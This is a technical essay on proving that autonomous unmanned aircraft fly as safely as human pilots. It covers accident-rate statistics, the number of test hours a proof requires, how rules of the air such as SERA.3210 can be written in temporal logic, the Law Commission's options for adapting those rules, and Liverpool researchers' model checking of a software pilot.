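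Most of the harm in human pilots' accident records is to people on board, whom an unmanned aircraft does not carry. All but five of the 321 people who died in US civil aviation accidents in 2024 were on board, according to the National Safety Council. AOPA found 25 general aviation accidents and incidents between 2013 and 2022 that harmed someone on the ground, and estimates that general aviation pilots fly about 28.5 million hours a year. If they flew that much throughout the decade, such an event happened about once in 11 million hours, which is close to the airlines' rate of fatal accidents. An unmanned aircraft that had to match private pilots only on harm to people on the ground would therefore face a standard nearly as strict as the airlines', even without counting the risk to people in other aircraft.

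Even the definition of an accident needs changing for drones, because the NTSB's definition starts from when a person boards the aircraft with the intention of flight.

### The accidents that pilots prevent

Investigators examine the few flights that go wrong in great detail, but hardly anyone collects data on what pilots do to keep the other flights safe. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) criticise this approach using an example from the Second World War. A team plotted the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that came back, to help decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the armour should go where these aircraft had few holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. The NASA team calls any prediction of how safe autonomous flight will be "incomplete and inherently suspect" without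 knowledge of what pilots do to keep flights safe.

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) contains some of the best figures on ordinary flights. The working group, made up of experts from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and universities, obtained combined results from 9,155 airline flights worldwide on which trained observers had noted threats, errors and how the crew dealt with them. It compared these with 26 accident reports, 20 reports on major incidents and 734 reports that pilots and controllers had volunteered to a confidential US reporting system.

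The observers noted an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned it and entered it into the flight computer. Malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the major incidents but a factor in only 15% of the accidents. The group regards the major incidents as cases where the pilots contained the problem, so the difference suggests that pilots are good at coping with broken equipment. The evidence is thin, though, because the 15% represents only four of 26 accidents. The group also warns that it chose its cases for their relevance to cockpit automation, so the percentages do not describe accidents in general.

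Pilots handle most malfunctions with a checklist, but some malfunctions don't have one. In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low altitude on the approach to Heathrow. Accident statistics count this flight like any other accident, although the British investigators called the situation unprecedented and credited the crew with keeping the aircraft under control and its wings level until it hit the ground.

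Holbrook (2024) reports in *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. Almost the same number results from assuming that pilots intervene to handle a malfunction on 20% of flights, that there are 1.6 accidents per million flights, and that pilot error contributes to 80% of those accidents. If the figure was derived roughly this way, it counts every malfunction as a danger that the pilot averted. The 20% figure doesn't measure severity, and many of those flights would have ended safely even if the crew had ignored the fault.

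How many would have ended badly matters a great deal to anyone designing a replacement for the pilot. Let h be the share of flights with a problem that would cause an accident if the pilot did nothing, and f the fraction of those problems that the pilot fails to resolve. Ignoring the accidents that pilots bring about by themselves,

accidents per flight = h · f

Accident statistics give only the product of two numbers, the share of flights with a malfunction that would be fatal if pilots did not resolve it and the share of those malfunctions that pilots fail to resolve. Suppose one flight in a million ends in a fatal accident and 20% of flights have a malfunction. If every malfunction would be fatal without the pilots' intervention, pilots resolve 99.9995% of them. If only one malfunction in a thousand would be, pilots resolve 99.5% of those. The accident rate is the same in both cases, but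 to match pilots, an autonomous aircraft's software would have to be a thousand times more reliable at handling such malfunctions in the first case than in the second.

Observing more flights would narrow this down, but a good outcome does not prove good piloting. The 2013 group reports what happened after unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside the limits for a normal landing. Pilots landed within all limits after 87% of these approaches and exceeded some limit on landing, for instance by touching down a little long, after 10%. They broke off only 3% and went around, and 98% of those go-arounds also exceeded some limit. A pilot who continues and lands safely may have judged the situation well or may have been lucky. Holbrook and colleagues criticise existing classification schemes for confusing good behaviour with good results.

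Published procedures don't reliably show what pilots do either. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than ten million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully kept to the published arrival route and altitudes. The analysts could not tell from the tracks why the rest deviated, though some may have been avoiding storms.

The NASA team interviewed airline pilots about what they do before trouble starts and searched flight recordings for the habits they described. In one recording, the crew reset the target speed early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. No pilot would report this, because nothing happened, and the pilots and controllers interviewed saw such adjustments as part of the job. More recently, a team from NASA and Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University has been recording crews in a simulator as they deal with heavy traffic, shifting winds and weather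 diversions, then having them talk through the recording. The researchers use speech recognition and language processing to identify how the crews anticipated problems. They are also developing a large language model to look for similar evidence in NTSB accident reports, according to Aviation Week. This work may produce a better description of competent flying, but simulator sessions cannot show how often pilots prevent accidents on real flights.

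### How many flight hours a proof takes

Suppose an engineer has settled on a human rate and wants to show by flying that the machine's is lower. The simplest model assumes that accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per flight hour. The probability of no accident in T hours is then

P(none) = e^(−λT)

When λT is 3, this probability is about 0.05. So if the true rate were 3/T or more, a test of T hours would be free of accidents at most 5% of the time. An engineer who sees no accident in T hours can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/T. Showing that the rate is below a limit L takes 3/L hours without an accident. For a limit of 1 in 100,000 hours, that is 300,000 hours.

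The table applies this to the human rates above and to the limit for catastrophic failures in paragraph 1309. The last column assumes a test fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day.

| Standard | Rate per 100,000 hours | Accident-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aviation, all accidents (2023) | 3.86 | 78,000 | under 3 months |
| Round figure | 1 | 300,000 | 10 months |
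| General aviation, fatal (2023) | 0.65 | 460,000 | 15 months |
| US airlines, all accidents (2001–2017) | 0.181 | 1.7 million | 4½ years |
| US airlines, fatal (2001–2017) | 0.006 | 49 million | 134 years |
| Paragraph 1309, catastrophic failure | 0.0001 | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

These are the shortest possible tests, and a good machine will often fail them because they allow no accidents. A machine whose true accident rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of passing, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. A single accident raises the total flight time needed for the 1-in-100,000 claim from 300,000 hours to about 474,000, though it does not prove the machine worse than a human.

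The classic statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. They call systems that fail less than once per ten million hours "ultrareliable" and conclude that no feasible amount of testing can establish such a low failure rate.

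Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around this, in which separate teams each write a version of a program and the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But this calculation assumes independence, and programmers tend to find the same problems hard. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million test cases, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For a very reliable system, testers could not check the assumption at all. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures.

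Human pilots fall on both sides of Butler and Finelli's threshold for ultrareliability. General aviation's fatal accident rate is about 65 times too high to count as ultrareliable, so a company with a large fleet could demonstrate that its aircraft match it. The airlines' fatal accident rate is just inside the ultrareliable range. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He shows that quantification works in at least one meaningful case, and argues that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk, but he doubts that quantification will be practical in every case.

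### When the human rate is uncertain and the software changes

The human accident rate, treated as exact so far, is also an estimate from a limited number of accidents. The general aviation rate for 2023 is based on 186 fatal accidents in 28.4 million hours, the total given in AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase*. Allowing for chance alone, the underlying rate could be anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.76 per 100,000 hours. The airline rate is based on at most 23 accidents, because the NTSB includes sabotage and terrorism in its accident counts but not in its rates. The true airline rate could easily be a third lower or 50% higher.

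A cautious regulator might require the machine to beat the lower end of the uncertainty range for the human accident rate. For the airlines, this raises the requirement from 49 million hours to about 77 million. That is stricter than necessary, because it allows for unfavourable chance error in both the human and machine records at once. A joint test, which calculates the probability that humans would have all the accidents and the machine none if their rates were equal, requires only a little over 52 million hours. Random error in the human record therefore matters far less than the choice of fleet and year. Using the provisional 2026 general aviation rate instead of the 2019 rate adds about 80% to the required hours.

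Software updates are a bigger problem, because the formula assumes that the accident rate stays the same for the whole test, and a new version may have a different rate. A company that fixes every fault it finds may therefore never finish testing any version. If the 100 aircraft received an update every month, each version would fly about 30,000 hours. Flying those hours without an accident would show only that the version's rate was below 10 per 100,000 hours, which is about fifteen times the fatal accident rate in general aviation.

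One response is to extrapolate with reliability growth models, which predict the latest version's failure rate from the trend across successive versions. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach the one-in-a-billion target after removing 23 bugs, but the last of these would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Results for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The method also assumes that the trend holds far beyond the data and that repairs do not introduce worse bugs.

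An engineer could argue instead that an update to the landing lights does not invalidate the evidence about collision avoidance. This argument is often reasonable, but the proof then depends on an analysis of the software as well as on the flight hours.

### Simulation and near misses as substitutes

A common proposal is to simulate most of these hours. A thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, would complete 49 million flight hours in about seven months. The result applies to real flights only if the simulated situations are realistic and occur as often as they do in reality, and if the program detects bad outcomes. It also covers only the hazards that somebody thought to include. Simulated hours put no limit on the rate of accidents from other hazards, so for those the 3/T rule still has to be applied to real flights. After 300,000 real hours without such an accident,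 the rate could still be as high as one in 100,000 hours.

Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing can work for slow systems. If a program received one input a day and testers could try each input in a tenth of a second, they could establish ultrareliability in about 16 months. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, which rules this out. Some of the pilot's decisions, such as whether to divert, are rare enough to test this way. But testers must also be able to tell whether each answer is right, and there is no agreed standard for judging decisions like these.

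Near misses are another substitute, because there are many more of them than accidents. If one near miss in a thousand becomes an accident, the machine would need only 49,000 hours without a near miss to show an airline-level fatal accident rate. But that ratio reflects how well human pilots recover from near misses. If the machine turned one near miss in ten into an accident, the same 49,000 hours would show only a general aviation rate.

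The 2013 figures suggest that near misses and accidents may have different causes. Malfunctions were common in the major incidents but uncommon in the accidents, while errors in flying the aircraft by hand contributed to more than 60% of the accidents. Counts of human pilots' near misses are also unreliable. The working group cautions that voluntary reports do not show how often events occur, because pilots choose what to report. An autonomous aircraft can log every close call automatically, so a direct comparison could make it look worse only because its records are complete.

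## Rules that call for a pilot's judgement

Accident records are a poor basis for proving that software flies as well as a pilot, so an engineer may prefer to prove that it follows the same rules, which are at least written down. In the UK, most are in the Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA), which Britain kept after leaving the European Union.

Some rules of the air are easy to turn into formulas. The Law Commission noted in 2024 that minimum heights and cruising levels are relatively easy to program because they are given in metres or feet. Other rules are open-textured, meaning that somebody has to judge how the words apply to the case at hand. The Commission's examples are the road traffic laws against driving "recklessly" or "dangerously". Right-of-way rules in the air also depend on judgement, although they look much more exact.

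### Translating the rule for converging aircraft

The CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way* settles which of two converging aircraft must yield. If they are at "approximately the same level", the one with the other on its right gives way. A first translation, from the point of view of the aircraft that runs the software, is

□ (converging ∧ right → give_way)

where ∧ means "and", and *right* is true when the other aircraft is on the right.

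*Give_way* needs a definition. An aircraft that has to keep out of the way may not cross above, below or ahead of the other unless it stays "well clear" and allows for wake turbulence. Let *intrude* be true whenever the aircraft crosses in one of these ways without meeting those conditions. Giving way then means not intruding, but for how long? An overtaking aircraft has to keep out of the way until it is "entirely past and clear", however the two move in the meantime. The paragraph on converging aircraft has no such ending. If the duty lapsed as soon as the aircraft stopped converging, the software could turn away, turn back to its route, converge again and weave towards the other aircraft. The engineer can borrow the ending from the overtaking rule:

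□ (converging ∧ right → (¬intrude U clear))

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the aircraft must not intrude before *clear* becomes true, and *clear* must eventually become true. This is sensible, but a lawyer could argue that the drafters left those words out on purpose.

Next, *converging*. Suppose the aircraft is flying north at 50 metres per second, about 100 knots. Another aircraft, 4 km to the east and 3 km to the north, is flying west at the same speed. If neither turns, the first aircraft will cross 1 km in front of the other after 60 seconds, and ten seconds later they will be about 700 metres apart, the closest they get. In general, if **r** is the other aircraft's relative position and **v** its relative velocity, the time to the closest approach and the distance at that moment are

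t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)  and  m = |**r** + t**v**|

An engineer might call the aircraft converging when t is between zero and some limit T, and m is less than some limit D. If D is 500 metres, the two aircraft in the example are not converging and the software may carry on. If D is 1 km, they are converging and the software has to give way, unless crossing 1 km in front counts as passing well clear. Detect-and-avoid standards now define "well clear" in numbers, but SERA.3210 does not, nor does it give values for T or D.

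To formalise "approximately the same level", a designer must choose a maximum height difference, H, and when to measure it. An aircraft 300 metres below and climbing at 5 metres per second will be at the same level in a minute. Software that compares only present heights will ignore it for most of that time.

The rule has no deadline, so a swerve in the last second satisfies the formula. Pilots would object, because the aircraft with right of way must maintain its heading and speed, and its pilot needs to see early on that the other aircraft is giving way. LTL puts events in order but does not measure time, so the engineer needs an extension that does. The engineer could then also require the aircraft giving way to be on a *safe* course, one that will not intrude, within τ seconds. Requiring a turn would be wrong, because if the aircraft with right of way had started 3 km east and 4 km north,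 the other would have passed behind it without turning. The choice of τ matters because, in a turn of three degrees per second, an aircraft at this speed moves about 130 metres off its original track in 10 seconds and about 480 metres in 20.

SERA.3210 also has separate rules for overtaking and for aircraft that meet head-on. It defines an overtaking aircraft exactly, as one that approaches another from behind at less than 70 degrees to the other's centreline. But it gives no angle for the head-on rule, which applies to aircraft approaching head-on "or approximately so". The difference matters because aircraft meeting head-on must each turn right, whereas in a converging encounter one of them must hold its course. If one manufacturer sets the head-on limit at 10 degrees and another at 15, their aircraft will apply different rules to the same encounter at 12 degrees.

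There are also exceptions for different types of aircraft, which rank balloons first, then gliders, then airships, and then aeroplanes and helicopters together. The software has to make its aircraft give way if the other aircraft ranks higher, or if they rank equally and the other is on the right.

The last exception, which requires any power-driven aircraft to give way to an aircraft "seen to be towing" something, makes the ranking inconsistent. Suppose an airship, which has engines, meets an aeroplane towing a glider. The aeroplane must give way to the airship because it is heavier than air, and the airship must give way to the aeroplane because it is towing. Under a literal reading, each also has right of way over the other and must hold its course. Two pilots would sort this out without much trouble, but a model checker would report that no behaviour satisfies the rules, and somebody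 would have to decide which exception takes precedence.

The duty to give way to an aircraft "seen" to be towing is also hard to specify. On a literal reading, an aircraft with a worse camera has fewer duties, because it sees fewer aircraft towing. An engineer could instead require it to give way to every aircraft that is in fact towing, although no sensor can guarantee detecting them all. The alternative is to require it to give way to every aircraft that a competent pilot would have seen to be towing, but that rule again depends on a human pilot's abilities. Similarly, a pilot must give way to an aircraft if "aware" that its manoeuvrability is impaired, and the Law Commission points out that an autonomous aircraft would need some way of knowing this.

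Leaving towing aside, the rule has become

□ (converging ∧ level ∧ (outranked ∨ (same_rank ∧ right)) → (¬intrude U clear) ∧ ◇≤τ safe)

where ∨ means "or" and ◇≤τ means "within τ seconds". *Converging* depends on T and D, and *level* on H.

The formula still covers only the aircraft that gives way. The other must hold its heading and speed, but its pilot cannot do so indefinitely if the first pilot has not noticed or has misjudged the situation. The CAA's *SERA.3201 General* provides that no rule relieves a pilot of responsibility for taking whatever action "will best avert collision". The aircraft with right of way must therefore stop holding its course at some point, but the rules do not specify when. If it turns too early, it may turn the same way as the aircraft that was about to give way, and if it turns too late, there is no room left. "Best" is also hard to apply because it depends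 on what the other pilot does next.

All these additions are the engineer's decisions and are not specified in law. A proof would show that the aircraft obeys the engineer's formula, but if D is 500 metres, a court could still decide that aircraft passing 700 metres apart were converging. The engineer cannot simply choose cautious values, because a larger D makes the aircraft give way more often when the other aircraft is on its right, but also hold its course more often when the other is on its left. Needless turns in busy airspace can also create new conflicts.

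### Permission to break the rules

Pilots may also break any of these rules for a good enough reason. Under the CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, the pilot-in-command may depart from them in circumstances that make it "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". The clause covers all the rules, so the engineer has to add it to each one. A rule □ φ becomes

□ (φ ∨ necessary)

A rule that depends on what is *necessary* permits anything if nobody defines the term. If software sets *necessary* to true before take-off and never changes it, a model checker will confirm that the software complies with every rule, even though it follows none of them as intended.

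A list of emergencies cannot fully define when breaking a rule is *necessary*, because no list can include an emergency that nobody has thought of. The Law Commission mentions bird strikes, icing, sudden loss of fuel and power, and getting lost as emergencies in which a pilot might disregard a height restriction or an airspace prohibition. If an engineer defined *necessary* as true in exactly these cases, a bird that dented a wingtip would suspend every rule, while an aircraft that met a cloud of sky lanterns drifting across its only permitted route would have to fly into them. More detailed entries would help only with the first problem.

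Listing departures from the rules in advance works when people plan them, but emergencies don't allow this kind of preparation. *Regulatory Article 2307*, the British armed forces' own rule on the subject, requires those in charge of flying to specify when tactical training might involve departing from the collision-avoidance rules, and to brief crews on another way of keeping aircraft apart.

Under a more promising definition, based on consequences, departing from a rule is necessary if every course that keeps to the rules is too dangerous and some other course is much safer. This needs no list, but an LTL formula is true or false of a single flight, and this condition also depends on courses the aircraft did not take. The engineer therefore needs a logic that can describe alternative futures, and the software needs a reliable forecast of the danger in each. Someone must also set a numerical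 threshold for "absolutely necessary" and decide, for example, whether cutting the chance of a crash from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 is enough to justify breaking a rule.

Another version of the clause, in the CAA's *NCO.GEN.105 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, sets a different test. It applies to non-commercial flights in simpler aircraft, and in an emergency that requires immediate action it allows a pilot to take any action "he/she considers necessary". This is a real test for a person, who can be dishonest about what they thought, but software would always pass it, because what software "considers" necessary is whatever its code computes.

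The vagueness does little harm with human pilots, because other people can review the decision afterwards. *PART 10 Prohibited behaviour, directives, rules, powers and penalties* of the Air Navigation Order 2016 requires a pilot who departs from the rules to avoid immediate danger to send the authorities a written account within ten days. The authorities can then judge that one case with all its details available. An autonomous aircraft could file such a report from its logs, but an engineer who wants a proof has to settle every case before the aircraft flies.

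### The Hudson River ditching

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost all thrust after hitting birds, and the pilot ditched in the Hudson River instead of returning to the airport. According to the Law Commission, investigators concluded that this decision gave the best chance of a survivable accident. The Commission uses the flight as an example of pilot discretion leading to a good outcome, but permission to depart from the rules is worth distinguishing from the skill to use that permission well.

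The permission is fairly easy to formalise. The flight was under American rules, and the pilot used the emergency permission in Section 91.3 (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 91.3*) to leave the planned route and descend towards a river in the middle of a city. Anyone listing emergencies would include a complete loss of thrust, so even a crude rule that suspends route and height limits when all engines fail would have allowed the ditching.

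The exception would also have allowed the aircraft to come down on a street. An exception only removes a prohibition, so adding one to a formula makes it accept more flights, both good and bad. The pilot's skill lay in choosing the river from everything the exception allowed, and then landing on it with the aircraft intact.

The commissioners describe a second ditching, in 2010, when a light aircraft came down in the River Derwent in Derbyshire after its engine failed. British investigators criticised the decision to ditch because landing in a field just beyond the river would have been safer. If engine failure counts as necessity, both ditchings satisfy the formula for the departure clause, although investigators praised only the first.

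To distinguish good landing choices from bad ones, a specification would have to require the software to choose the landing place with the best chance of survival. Software might calculate how far the aircraft can glide better than a person could, but it would also have to judge whether a field is soft or a stretch of river is free of boats. If nobody is on board, only the survival of people outside the aircraft counts, so the right choice could be different. The requirement to maximise survival concerns outcomes, and an engineer could check it only against a model of every place where the aircraft might land.

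### Airmanship

Pilots call this kind of competence airmanship, meaning the judgement and habits of a good pilot that the written rules do not spell out. Much of it concerns ordinary flying. For example, a pilot who gives way may turn earlier and more sharply than necessary so that the other pilot can see they are giving way. SERA.3210 does not require this, and a pilot whose turn is barely visible breaks no rule if it keeps the aircraft well clear.

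Interviews with pilots produce good examples of airmanship but not a complete specification of it, partly because pilots describe what they remember. They tend to remember unusual events rather than the small adjustments that NASA's interviewees saw as part of the job.

Examples also don't settle what the general rule should be. Suppose a pilot says, "I stayed well away from a glider near a ridge because it was likely to turn back towards me." An engineer could turn this into a rule about gliders near ridges, about all gliders, or about any aircraft whose next turn is predictable. All three rules fit the example, but they require different things when the software meets a paraglider over flat ground. The engineer can ask the pilot about the paraglider too, but there will always be cases they haven't discussed. The pilot's answers are also open-textured, since "well away" is no more exact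 than "well clear".

Another pilot may disagree about the glider. That is not necessarily a problem, but the engineer has to decide whether to allow both responses or choose one.

Interviews can provide a set of separate properties to check. The Liverpool researchers checked 23 for their software pilot, drawn from the rules of the air and from airmanship. Any failure is a real fault in the software, but passing every check shows good airmanship only in the situations that somebody thought to describe.

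### How the Law Commission would adapt the rules

The Law Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without using formal logic. It said that programmers would have to foresee every situation, every appropriate interpretation of the rules and every exception, and also formalise "human discretion and personal value judgements". Some rules also pose practical difficulties. For example, an intercepted aircraft must recognise that a military aircraft rocking its wings and flashing its lights means "follow me", and must rock its own wings in reply.

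The commissioners asked whether autonomous aircraft should be free to operate outside the rules in an emergency or should have a comprehensive set of emergency rules. When they had asked a comparable question about self-driving cars some years earlier, only 52% of respondents thought a car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid an accident. Supporters wanted the car to have every option a human driver has, while opponents worried about pedestrians. The commissioners decided that hard rules for such situations would be difficult to set and recommended a forum to work on the question.

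They set out three ways of adapting the rules of the air. One is for the government to amend the existing rules to cover every aircraft, with or without a pilot. Everyone would share one rulebook, but it might become unwieldy and diverge from Annex 2 of the Chicago Convention, the international model for the rules of the air. Annex 2 is built around the pilot-in-command. The amendments might also be premature, because the technology is changing faster than the law can.

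Alternatively, the CAA could keep deciding which rules apply to which operation. It already does this in the specific category, where only a few of SERA's requirements apply, including those on collision avoidance and right of way, and the CAA can add more as a condition of approval. In the low-risk open category, the rules of the air do not apply. Deciding case by case is flexible but laborious, and applicants cannot be sure in advance what the CAA will require. It also stops working once unmanned aircraft mix freely with other aircraft, because a pilot who meets an unmanned aircraft needs to know how it will behave.

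The remaining option was to write new rules for unmanned aircraft only. In 2020, NASA had proposed "digital flight rules" to be used alongside the existing rules for flying by sight and by instruments. Aircraft would exchange their positions and plans electronically and use this information to stay apart, instead of relying on a controller or on looking out of the window. NASA gave no date for adopting the rules, and the required equipment was not yet common.

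In its final report of May 2026, the Law Commission concluded that the flexible, case-by-case approach is workable for now. The UK is in what the commissioners call an accommodation phase, between keeping unmanned aircraft in separate airspace and letting them fly anywhere. Flights beyond the remote pilot's sight mostly take place in Temporary Reserved Areas, where other aircraft have some managed access. The commissioners argue that the CAA can pick the rules for each operation and admit only aircraft that meet the essential safety requirements, while air navigation service providers manage the traffic that enters. They also think that regulators should learn from experience before writing permanent rules, and that flexibility keeps the UK aligned with international work at ICAO. The most fundamental problems concern autonomous flight, which they do not expect in the medium term.

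These are good reasons for a regulator to wait, but they do not make the rules easier to formalise. The air navigation providers can manage the traffic because the airspace is reserved, and the last reason relies on a remote pilot to supply the judgement for now. The commissioners accept this, and recommend that the government set up a forum on how the rules should apply to unmanned and autonomous aircraft. The forum could propose reforms but not make them. Some of the people they consulted wanted work to start sooner on particular rules, including right of way for unmanned aircraft and emergency procedures for automated systems.

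One argument for writing separate machine rules sooner is that engineers are already choosing values for T, D and H, and without a public rule each manufacturer can choose its own. Regulators could write a new rule as a formula from the start and run it through a model checker before publishing it, which would expose conflicts like the one between the airship and the tug. The 70-degree limit for overtaking shows that at least some right-of-way rules can contain numbers and still be usable.

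Unmanned aircraft will share the sky with pilots who follow the old rules. A simple new rule that unmanned aircraft always give way could lead both aircraft to manoeuvre at once, because a pilot who sees a drone on the right must give way to it under SERA.3210 and may not be able to tell that it is unmanned. Rules for machines alone would work best where only machines fly. Elsewhere, regulators would have to change the rules for human pilots too, and the commissioners are right that they should not do so before anyone knows what the machines can do.

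### Ranking the rules and limiting where they apply

Engineers can reduce the problem without waiting for new law. One method is to rank the rules, for example with avoiding collisions first, then right of way, then keeping to the planned route. The software compares several possible courses on the top rule, rejects those that do worse, then compares the rest on the second rule, and so on. It departs from a rule only when a more important one requires it, so the departure clause no longer needs a list of emergencies. This method has some legal basis, since SERA.3201 already puts averting a collision above the other rules.

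A strict ranking can lead to absurd choices, however. If one course has a collision risk of 10 in a million and another has a risk of 9.999 in a million but crosses prohibited airspace, the software will select the course through prohibited airspace. The engineer can make the software ignore differences below a threshold, but must then choose the threshold. The order of the rules is also a value judgement, particularly when one rule protects people in the air and another protects people on the ground.

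Defeasible logic handles exceptions more directly. In this kind of logic a rule normally holds, but a stronger rule can defeat it. For the software flying a glider, part of SERA.3210 might read:

- Rule 1: if the other aircraft is on the right, give way.
- Rule 2: if the other aircraft is an aeroplane, hold course.
- Rule 2 is stronger than rule 1.

The engineer can add exceptions without rewriting rule 1, and the result stays close to the legal text, which also sets out exceptions to a rule ("except as follows"). When two rules conflict and neither is stronger, as with the airship and the tug, a cautious version of the logic yields no conclusion, so the engineer can see that a decision is missing. But defeasible logic only organises the exceptions people have written down. It does not define "converging" or supply an exception for an emergency nobody foresaw.

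Another approach is to restrict where the aircraft flies so that the difficult words in the rules never have to be applied. If an operator keeps a drone in a reserved area with no airships, gliders or towing aircraft, the engineer can drop those exceptions and treat the restrictions as assumptions of the proof, as in the contracts that Sogokon and colleagues describe. The CAA's case-by-case approvals make present operations manageable in this way. The proof then depends on someone keeping the other aircraft out. It no longer applies if a lost glider strays into the area, a situation in which a pilot might use the departure clause.

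### Using software to translate the rules

Large language models can draft formulas from the text of a rule, which could save engineers a lot of work. SERA.3210 has about 15 provisions, not counting the part on surface movement. If a model gets each one right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of getting them all right. Somebody therefore has to check the formulas, and the errors can be hard to spot.

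People make such errors too. In one paragraph of its 2024 paper, the Law Commission correctly explains that an aircraft with another on its right must give way. The next paragraph introduces the exceptions with "An aircraft on the right must give way", which reverses the rule. The reversed rule can be translated into a well-formed logical formula, and a model checker could prove that an aircraft always obeys it. Aircraft that all followed the reversed rule might avoid one another, but if one of them met a pilot on its right who was following the real rule, both would hold their course.

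Software can catch some errors, such as a formula that contradicts another or that no flight could break. To catch a reversed rule, the engineer needs examples with known answers. A pilot could describe a few dozen encounters and say who should give way in each, and the reversed formula would fail on the first example in which an aircraft approached from the right. This works well for the list of exceptions, where the answers are mostly clear, but badly for "approximately the same level", because pilots may disagree near the limit and the legal text contains no answer to compare with. A translator that fills in 150 metres hides a decision that the engineer should make. It should leave the number blank so that a person has to choose it and give a reason.

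## Model checking a software pilot against rules and airmanship

Between 2011 and 2014, researchers at the University of Liverpool wrote a software pilot for a simulated unmanned aircraft, translated some of the rules of the air into logic, and used a model checker to determine whether the software obeyed them. They also interviewed experts about airmanship and translated some of their answers into logic. This is probably the most direct attempt to verify human equivalence.

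In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues reasoned that the software has to decide as a human pilot should. Human behaviour is very difficult to analyse, but pilots are supposed to follow the rules of the air, so the researchers checked the software against those rules. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer 2011 report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, refers instead to the decisions a pilot "would" make. Real pilots do not always do what they should, and checking software against the rules does not show what they would do.

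### An agent with beliefs, goals and plans

The software pilot, which the researchers call the Executive, is a rational agent, meaning a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in a database, such as altitude(1000), and a goal is an entry for something the program has yet to do. A plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, published in 2012, give a plan for meeting another aircraft head-on:

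- Trigger: a new belief that the head-on alert is on.
- Condition: the agent believes it is in flight phase X, for example cruise.
- Actions: store X, switch to the "emergency avoid" phase, and tell the autopilot.

When the alert goes off, another plan restores phase X. The researchers stress that "belief" is a metaphor. They chose it because people find it natural to describe decisions this way, and because an engineer can look up which beliefs and plans led to an action.

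The Executive makes only the high-level decisions. If it decides to fly a heading of 210 degrees, it sends that number to the flight control system, which works out how to move the control surfaces. A separate program, the Planner, calculates routes, including those around other aircraft, and the Executive accepts or rejects them. The Executive polls its seven subsystems in turn: air traffic control, the detect-and-avoid sensor, weather and airspace notices, fuel, navigation, the Planner, and the health of the aircraft. Polling prevents the subsystems from flooding the Executive with messages and leaves fewer situations to check.

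### How the checker explores the program

With the belief operator, written B, the rule against taxiing without permission becomes

□ (B(taxiing) → B(taxi_clearance_given))

The researchers use similar operators for the agent's goals, intentions and actions.

They began with Spin, a widely used model checker that works on a separate model of the program. They then moved to Agent JPF, which runs the agent program itself, one step at a time, and tests the formula at each step. When more than one thing could happen next, it tries one and later returns to try the others. Most of these alternatives come from the agent's surroundings. For example, when the Executive polls its sensor, the result may be "intruder" or "nothing", and the checker follows both. Twenty polls with two possible results each give more than a million sequences, but when two sequences leave the program in the same state, the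 checker explores what follows only once.

Spin took milliseconds to check a rule, while Agent JPF took minutes or hours. One later check covered only 365 distinct states and still ran for nearly two hours. But Agent JPF checks the program that flies the simulated aircraft, so there is no separate model that might have left something out.

### The first three rules

The 2011 experiments covered three rules: turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and do not taxi without permission. The two turning rules interested the researchers because they can conflict. They gave collision avoidance priority, then removed that priority to see what would happen. The altered agent began a right turn to avoid the other aircraft but then turned left to navigate, and the model checker detected the error.

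Another version of the agent could break the head-on rule. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would bring the two together. The agent turns left too, as Webster and colleagues think a rational pilot would. This agent would have failed the original formula, so they wrote separate ones for when the agent believes the other aircraft will turn right, believes it will turn left, or does not know. The agent passed all of them.

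This is a sensible way to formalise a piece of airmanship, but the formulas now come from the people who wrote the program rather than from the law. If a gust made the wing drop and the other pilot then turns right, the agent's left turn is a mistake that the checker cannot detect, because the formula contains the same mistake.

Formulas can also contain simple errors. In the longer report, the agent's clearance rule has an extra "not", so the agent may taxi only *without* clearance. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the rule is correct in the conference paper.

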